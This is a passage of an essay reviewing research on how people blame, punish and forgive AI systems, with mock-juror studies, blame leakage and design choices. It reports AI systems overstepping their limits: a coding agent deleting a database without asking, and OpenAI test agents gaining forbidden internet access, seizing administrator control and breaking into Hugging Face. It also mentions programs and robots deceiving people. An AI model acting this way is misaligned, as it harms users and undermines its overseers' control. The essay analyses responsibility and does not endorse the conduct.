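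Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and were less willing to say that it knew about the risk, although the story said that it did. Adding emotions did not increase blame or perceived knowledge. This favours the cause-and-duty account, which requires a culprit to understand the risk but not to feel anything. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants believed that the robot felt distress, and a low battery is not a very convincing source of suffering. Their conclusion that theory of mind is the threshold for blame also goes a little beyond the design, because the intermediate robot gained several abilities at once. The concept of human health alone might have been enough.

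Participants thought the simplest robot's action was just as wrong as the others', but they blamed it less. Blame ratings therefore measure more than disapproval of what happened. They seem to include a judgement that the robot could have been expected to know better, which people don't make when they say a brake pad caused a crash.

### Punishment that people expect to fail

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes experiments in which penalties such as minus points or a drain on power serve to train a machine, and contrasts this with punishment that is supposed to be deserved. A person who only wants to train a robot is treating it objectively, in Strawson's sense, even if they call the training punishment.

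Participants in Lima and colleagues' study seem at first to have wanted something like training for machines. Those assigned to a machine rated what punishing it would achieve before they read about its offence, using a five-point scale centred on zero. On average, they doubted that punishment would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but thought that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). A court would have little to take away from a machine that had neither.

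In Lima and colleagues' survey, participants who had more faith in reform wanted no more punishment for the machine than anyone else (a correlation of −.02), whereas those who had more faith in deterrence (.34) or retribution (.28) wanted more. This counts against the paper's suggestion that reform may be the main point of punishing a machine. Those who wanted more punishment may have hoped it would teach humans something, but the survey didn't ask about that. Participants also disagreed more than the averages show, since a substantial number wanted no punishment at all.

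People can act more vengefully towards machines than their opinions suggest. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program deceived participants about how it was splitting a shared fund. When participants discovered this, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. Afterwards they acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer, so their sacrifice looks more like retaliation than an attempt to deal with a faulty device.

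The accounts of blame also disagree on whether a machine's feelings make people want to punish it more or less. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies in which people watched videos of either an emotional or an unemotional robot admitting to wrongdoing. The wish to punish seemed to depend more on the robot's apparent lack of emotion than on its perceived agency. This fits poorly with the whole-mind account, which treats punishment as pointless unless the culprit can suffer. It fits typecasting, under which an unfeeling machine makes a better culprit, but it also has an everyday explanation, which is that people are often harsher towards wrongdoers who admit what they did without seeming sorry.

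In Lee and colleagues' third study, run in a laboratory, participants did not want to blame or punish the robot. Meeting a robot in person may make people more lenient, or it may just make it more obvious that the robot is a machine.

Even severe punishment of an AI might not satisfy a victim. Some legal scholars have proposed deletion as an AI equivalent of the death penalty, but Ungless and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't see being switched off as inherently harmful. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law either punishes an AI in a way that feels empty or punishes a human whom the victim doesn't hold responsible. This gap resembles Danaher's retribution gap, but it depends on what satisfies victims rather than on who deserves to suffer, so researchers could measure it directly.

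### Forgiveness, gratitude and guilt

If people are harsher toward machines that seem to lack feeling, they should be more forgiving of machines that seem to feel. Yam, Bigman and colleagues studied this in *Robots at Work* at what they describe as the world's first robot-staffed hotel. Guests were generally more satisfied when the robots seemed humanlike. The robots' perceived experience, or capacity to feel, explained this effect, but their perceived agency did not. Bad service also reduced satisfaction less among guests who attributed more feeling to the robots. *Robots at Work* reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with a service robot.

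This is among the better evidence that people react less harshly to a machine that fails them when they think it can feel, as moral typecasting predicts. But the study measured satisfaction, not forgiveness. Guests can forgive a robot only if they first hold the mistake against it, and they may have found it too charming to mind. The effect is also compatible with the studies in which people blamed a machine more when they saw feeling in it. A guest could think a sensitive robot should have known better and still be gentler with it, as people often are with a new waiter who is visibly embarrassed.

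This leniency is easier to see when a robot apologises. Workplace Insight (2021) reports research in which people criticised humanoid robots more than others for service failures, but were more likely to forgive them after a sincere apology. Mental Floss' *Humans May Value Relatability Over Efficiency in Robots* describes a small study in which a kitchen robot called BERT C dropped an egg, said sorry, looked disappointed and tried again. Fifteen of the 21 volunteers said they would choose it for work-related tasks, although its communication made it much slower than a robot that made no mistakes.

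When BERT C asked one of those volunteers for a job, the volunteer lied to spare its feelings. Bonnefon and colleagues mention a finding that people hesitate to knock down a tower of blocks that a robot has built and pretends to care about. Both cases suggest something like guilt in advance, but neither shows guilt itself. To show that, researchers would have to find out whether people feel bad afterwards and whether they try to make it up to the robot.

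Gratitude is just as hard to establish. Bonnefon and colleagues note that Reddit users sometimes congratulate bots on good behaviour, but this could easily be a joke. Economic games are a stricter test. In a trust game, the first player takes a risk that pays off only if the second player sends money back. In one that Bonnefon and colleagues report, 75% of people repaid a human's trust and only 34% repaid a machine's. This suggests that people feel less obliged to machines, unless they again just saw no point in giving one money. In a review of 160 such experiments, 82% of the instructions didn't explain what happened to the machine's winnings.

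People seem to respond to an algorithm's decisions with less praise as well as less outrage. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, a company's reputation improved less when its algorithm reduced gender inequality than when its employees did. People who think an algorithm can't be prejudiced presumably don't think it cares about equality either. But the study measured praise for the company, not credit for the algorithm itself. Lima and colleagues cite an experiment on AI art that tested credit more directly. People held an AI system more responsible for a painting when it was described as a humanlike agent instead of a tool.

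### Resentment or fault-finding

Researchers seldom ask people whether they resent a machine, and the questions they do ask can combine very different reactions. Ungless and colleagues mention a study of a self-driving car accident in which researchers measured blame by asking whether the engineer should be punished, whether the company should be punished financially and whether the car should be destroyed. A participant could want the car destroyed out of anger or because it was dangerous.

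Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie lied to college students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. Many became visibly upset and confronted it. The students held the robot less accountable than they would a human, but more accountable than a vending machine.

Companionship may also involve the participant stance, since it is hard to be friends with something while regarding it purely as equipment. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) created a companion called Jackie on Replika and had 46 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Half had read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half that it had neither. Participants then rated how well they could bond with Jackie and how far it could inspire or improve them. Those who had read that Jackie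 had a mind gave higher ratings for bonding but not for self-improvement, although most of the averages were below the midpoint.

Participants who already saw more feeling in AI tended to see more potential for bonding, while those who already saw more agency tended to see more potential for self-improvement. Only bonding clearly involves treating the machine as somebody, since a person can also improve herself with a textbook. The sample was small, and Banks and Li couldn't confirm that the descriptions had changed how much mind people saw in Jackie.

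Most signs of the participant stance come from people who dealt with a machine themselves, whether they argued with Robovie, paid to spite a computer or lied to protect a kitchen robot's feelings. The findings that fit fault-finding come mostly from people who read about a machine harming somebody else. They blamed a self-driving car more than a driver, perhaps because they expected more of it, and when an AI gave a discriminatory explanation, they put extra blame only on its developer and user. *Guilty Artificial Minds* falls between the two, because its participants attributed a guilty state of mind to the robot but were less willing to blame it once there were victims. Lee and colleagues' laboratory study is the clearest exception, since people met the robot and still didn't want to blame or punish it.

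An apology could help show whether people resent a machine or are only diagnosing a fault. After a coding agent deletes someone's notes, researchers could vary both whether it apologises and whether an engineer fixes the fault. Users who resent the agent should soften after an apology even if the fault remains, while users who are only diagnosing a device should care about the repair. The apology would have to avoid any promise to do better, because users who are diagnosing the device might reasonably take that as evidence that the fault was gone.

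## Who else is blamed, and what design can change

Blaming a coding agent for deleting a database becomes a practical problem if it leaves less blame for the people and firms around the agent. They can pay for the loss and decide that the next version should ask before deleting anything, while the agent can do neither. Ladak and colleagues worry that if people saw as much moral agency in a chatbot as in a corporation, the chatbot's developers might escape responsibility for the harm it did.

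Blame for one party doesn't always reduce blame for another. Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed a factory robot more than a machine, but blamed the safety manager about equally in both versions. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror study, describe a less reassuring experiment by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti. When a story about an AI failure included a moral violation, participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but no more or less by the organisation, programmers or users behind it, even though the act was worse.

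Joo found that a humanlike AI drew blame away from the company in studies where the shares of blame had to total 100%. That rule is artificial in an experiment, but jurors in many American courts also divide fault in percentages, which a judge converts into money. Jurors can't assign any fault to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. We therefore can't tell from real verdicts whether jurors wanted to blame the AI, or who got the blame instead.

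### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits. In each lawsuit, a victim who had lost $100,000 was suing both the user of a generative AI system and its deployer, the company that had developed the system and made it available.

In one case, a fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the second, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.

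The fourth case resembles PocketOS. A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website without mentioning that the server also held a neighbour's business data. The AI found the server full, assumed old orders were no longer needed and deleted them without asking. Most of the orders belonged to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Before presenting the cases, the researchers taught the jurors what counts as legal fault. The act must show a lack of reasonable care, the harm must be unlikely to have happened without the act, and harm of that kind must be foreseeable. The jurors then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. After learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

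Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI in 40% of judgements about the leaked novel and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in 16% for the fake kidnapping and under 10% for the diet. The diet plan was safe apart from the fasting, and nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI's recording, so jurors mostly blamed the AI where it had clearly contributed to the harm, which fits the cause-and-duty account.

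Some jurors saw the AI as separate from its maker. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted data and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

These differences were only weakly related to how much mind jurors saw in the AI they used every day. The confidence intervals for the correlations with blame reached only about 0.25, so a modest link is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

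Jurors' views on causes and duties predicted their verdicts better. When a juror's yes-or-no answers about the victim, deployer and user put one party higher on the path model than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received similar shares only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. The path model seems better at ranking parties than at predicting how much blame each receives. The researchers had also just taught the jurors legal tests that resemble the model, and didn't ask them the same questions about the AI.

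### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share of the fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They illustrate it with three jurors who began with the same verdict on the leaked novel:

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| P167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
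| P099, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| P033, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, which would give 10% to the victim, 55% to the deployer and 35% to the user. P167 gave these shares, so nothing leaked. P099 gave the victim 2 extra points and the user 6, so 8 points leaked. P033 gave the victim 15 extra points and the user 10, so 25 points leaked.

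Under the proportional measure, the victim, deployer and user should keep the same shares relative to one another. If the AI's share was *a* and a party's share was *s*, the party's new share should be 100*s*/(100 − *a*). This gives the victim 100 × 10/85, or 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. P099's verdict matches these figures after rounding, so it shows no proportional leakage. P033's verdict is still 13.2 points too high for the victim and 3.8 too high for the user, for a total leak of 17 points.

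Juror P033 moved 25 points of blame to the victim and user. The AI had held only 15, and the deployer's share fell too, so this juror must have changed their mind about the deployer as well as reassigning the AI's share.

Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 judgements. By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of these (73%): to the user only in 31, to the victim only in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 out of 95 (27%). This measure excludes two judgements that gave the AI all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from jurors who, like P099, did little more than scale up their earlier answers.

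Whether P099 was too lenient on the company depends on whether an AI is legally more like an employee or a bankrupt defendant. If it is like an employee, the deployer should be liable for all of its fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the employee's share to the employer's. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, American courts usually divide its share among the other parties in proportion to their fault, as P099 did.

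The comparison with an employee seems better when a company uses an agent for a job it would otherwise have hired someone to do. It would be strange if the company could reduce its liability just by replacing the employee with software. One juror in the diet case reasoned similarly: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

Suppose the author of the leaked novel is entitled to $100,000 minus his own share of the fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. He can recover $90,000 under P167's verdict but only $75,000 under P033's. If the user has no money, the author gets only the deployer's share, which is $55,000 under P167's verdict and $30,000 under P033's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the whole award from either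 of them. The author could then recover $75,000 from the deployer even under P033's verdict. He would still get $15,000 less than under P167's, because P033's verdict puts more of the blame on him.

Jurors may shift blame to the victim less often when the victim has done nothing wrong. The researchers made the victim partly to blame in every case because they also wanted to test legal rules about careless victims. PocketOS's customers, by contrast, had only booked cars. Some jurors might also have changed their answers the second time even if the AI had remained a party. To find out how many, researchers could ask another group to divide the fault twice among the same four parties.

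### When a person and a machine both fail

In the deleted-data case, both the restaurant owner and the AI made mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied such joint failures with stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, the secondary driver could override, and either could be a human or a machine.

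In some stories, only the secondary driver made a mistake, swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. Participants blamed a human and a machine about equally for this mistake. In other stories, both drivers made mistakes, as the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants) and at least 13 in the second (382 participants).

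The first study also included cars with two machine drivers. Participants blamed a machine main driver more when its backup was another machine (an average rating of 68) than when its backup was a human (57), although the main driver did the same thing in both cases. The whole-mind account predicts this, while the cause-and-duty account predicts little difference when the backups are equally capable. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they probably weren't excusing the machine as the weaker driver.

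However, Awad and colleagues combined the ratings for the car with those for its manufacturer. The manufacturer is presumably responsible for both mistakes in a car with two machines, but for only one if the backup is human. Participants could have blamed the manufacturer more for that reason alone, which would fit the cause-and-duty account. The difference between human and machine also disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

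Bonnefon and colleagues say that it isn't clear why people blame machines more when they fail alone but humans more when both fail, and that most of the evidence comes from driving. The combined ratings suggest that a careless human may reduce blame for the manufacturer as well as for the car, so the blame taken off the car doesn't simply pass to its manufacturer.

Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in press coverage of the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. One crash can't confirm a general tendency, but it shows why Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of such cars.

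In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, to argue that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

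Elish's moral crumple zone describes people who are blamed despite having little chance to prevent the harm, such as a supervisor who has two seconds to take over from a car that has driven itself for an hour. It doesn't cover every human who gets more blame than a machine. A driver who sees a pedestrian and could easily brake deserves some blame, even if the car should have braked too. Blame leakage is different because it can reach a victim who never operated the system.

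### Blame after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the coverage described the software as the actor, as in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026). In *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026), the agent did the hacking and the company failed to notice, though "responsible" may mean only that the agent caused the break-in.

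A firm can describe its model as the culprit and still accept the blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought that talk of an AI "going rogue" amounted to saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". But in the same article, a co-founder of Hugging Face said OpenAI had contacted his company to take responsibility.

US officials have mostly blamed the company. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the break-in "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". He also told a House committee that AI developers should be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was opposing a liability exemption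 that he said the labs wanted, so his remarks were a policy argument as well as a reaction to the break-in.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the mock-juror study, lists investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. We can't conclude from these investigations that officials don't blame the agents, because nobody can subpoena an agent. Officials are in the same position as the mock jurors after the AI had been removed from the case.

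Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that "rogue agent" language hides decisions made by OpenAI's managers. By their account, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access on 26 May and did not shut them down. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system with administrator-level access. It added partial protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in began a few days later. On the path model, this is evidence that the company could and should have prevented the break-in. Their opinion piece argues for corporate accountability, so OpenAI might describe some of these decisions differently.

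There seems to be no published poll on whom the public blames for the break-in. We also don't know whether the word "rogue" makes people blame the company less. Researchers could test this by showing people the same news report with either "rogue agents escaped from a test" or "OpenAI's test let its agents out", then asking them to rate separately how much they blame the agents and the company.

### Three ways to change the design

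Companies can influence blame and sympathy by changing how their machines look and talk, and what they tell people about who is in charge. This table gives the predicted effects on people's reactions to the machine. For the cause-and-duty account, it covers only blame.

| Design choice | Typecasting | Whole-mind account | Cause-and-duty account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer signs of autonomy | Less blame; more sympathy | Less blame; little change in sympathy | Less blame if the machine seems less able to prevent harm |
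| Fewer signs of feeling | More blame; less sympathy | Less blame; less sympathy | No change in blame |
| A named responsible firm | Less blame; perhaps more sympathy if the machine seems to feel | Less blame, but naming a person would reduce it more; little change in sympathy | Less blame if the firm's role leaves the machine less to prevent |

Among the design features that might affect blame, signs of autonomy have the best evidence. People blamed the armed robot ABTAC less when it seemed less sophisticated, and Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people held crime-prediction software less responsible when it was less autonomous. But making a machine seem less autonomous may also reduce concern for it, which is the opposite of what moral typecasting predicts. People in the Corion experiments gave AI more moral consideration after reading about an autonomous assistant. There is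 also no good evidence that the blame would shift to the firm, since blame for ABTAC's operator and officer barely changed.

Removing signs of feeling would probably reduce sympathy. Ladak and colleagues mention a study of 11 design features in which expressing emotion was among the strongest predictors of moral patiency. How removing them would affect blame is much less certain. Adding emotions to Jarvis, the robot that used fertiliser, made no difference to blame, but people in Lee and colleagues' online studies seemed more inclined to punish a robot that showed no emotion.

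Guests at the robot-staffed hotel minded bad service less when they saw more feeling in the robots. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company that wants patient customers has a reason to make its machines seem sensitive even if they feel nothing. In that case, the customers' patience mainly benefits the company.

Naming a responsible firm is the design choice researchers have tested least. The mock jurors knew who the deployer was and learned that the AI couldn't be at fault, but nobody told them that the deployer was responsible for what the AI did. Researchers could tell half the jurors this and see whether they blame victims and users less than the other half do.

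People see firms as planning well and feeling little, so on the whole-mind account a firm falls short as a culprit in some of the same ways a machine does. A named manager might satisfy people more. But a manager who can't inspect or stop the system would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they couldn't control.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, offer a partial solution for government offices. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between an AI system and the organisation around it, result from design decisions and are not inevitable. Their framework requires clear lines of accountability to human beings, and a way for people who work with an AI to check whether it is working properly. Otherwise, an official could be accountable for decisions she had no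 way of checking. They support the framework with arguments, not experiments, so whether it would change whom citizens blame is unknown.

Even a sensible safety feature can move blame to the wrong person. The confirmation step that Jer Crane wanted might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But suppose the agent had shown a tired employee a warning full of storage identifiers, and she had clicked "approve". People would probably blame her, since she had the last chance to prevent the loss. That would be fair only if the warning had stated in plain words that she was about to delete the live database and its backups.

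### Matching appearances to abilities

Designers could match signs of autonomy or feeling to what the machine can do, rather than always reducing them. An agent that can delete a database without permission should look that autonomous, because a user who mistakes it for autocomplete may give it far too much access. A customer-service chatbot that has to pass every refund request to a human shouldn't say "I've decided to refuse your refund", because the customer will get angry with the chatbot instead of the person who made the decision.

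Matching is fairly practical for autonomy, since a company can list what its agent may do without approval. It is much harder for feeling, because the researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed disagreed about how likely it is that any AI system already feels anything. A designer who is confident that a chatbot feels nothing has good reason to stop it pleading with users. But if the designer is wrong, that decision hides suffering from the people best placed to notice it.

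Matching can also conflict with the aim of keeping blame on the company. An honest description of a very autonomous agent may increase blame for the agent, as the ABTAC experiment suggests. A company shouldn't hide its agent's autonomy for that reason, but it could describe the autonomy as a permission the company has given. "We allow this agent to delete files without asking you" is as accurate as "this agent acts independently", and it makes clear that the company made the decision. An experiment could easily test whether people would blame the company more after reading it.

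People may react to machines the same way whatever designers do. ELIZA impressed its users without a face or voice, and Ferdig and Mishra's participants paid to spite a computer that had no use for money. If people react this way even when they know they are dealing with a machine, a "this system has no feelings" label is unlikely to stop them.

Changing a word or two in Dawtry and Callan's accident reports changed how much people blamed a robot, so design may still help despite the objection. But the changes in blame were small, and people put some blame on the robot in every version. It may therefore be easier to change what happens to the blame than to prevent it. A court could let jurors assign fault to an AI and then add its share to the deployer's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's share. The company would then owe the neighbour for the 65% of the fault that the juror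 gave the AI for the deleted data, however angry he was with the AI.
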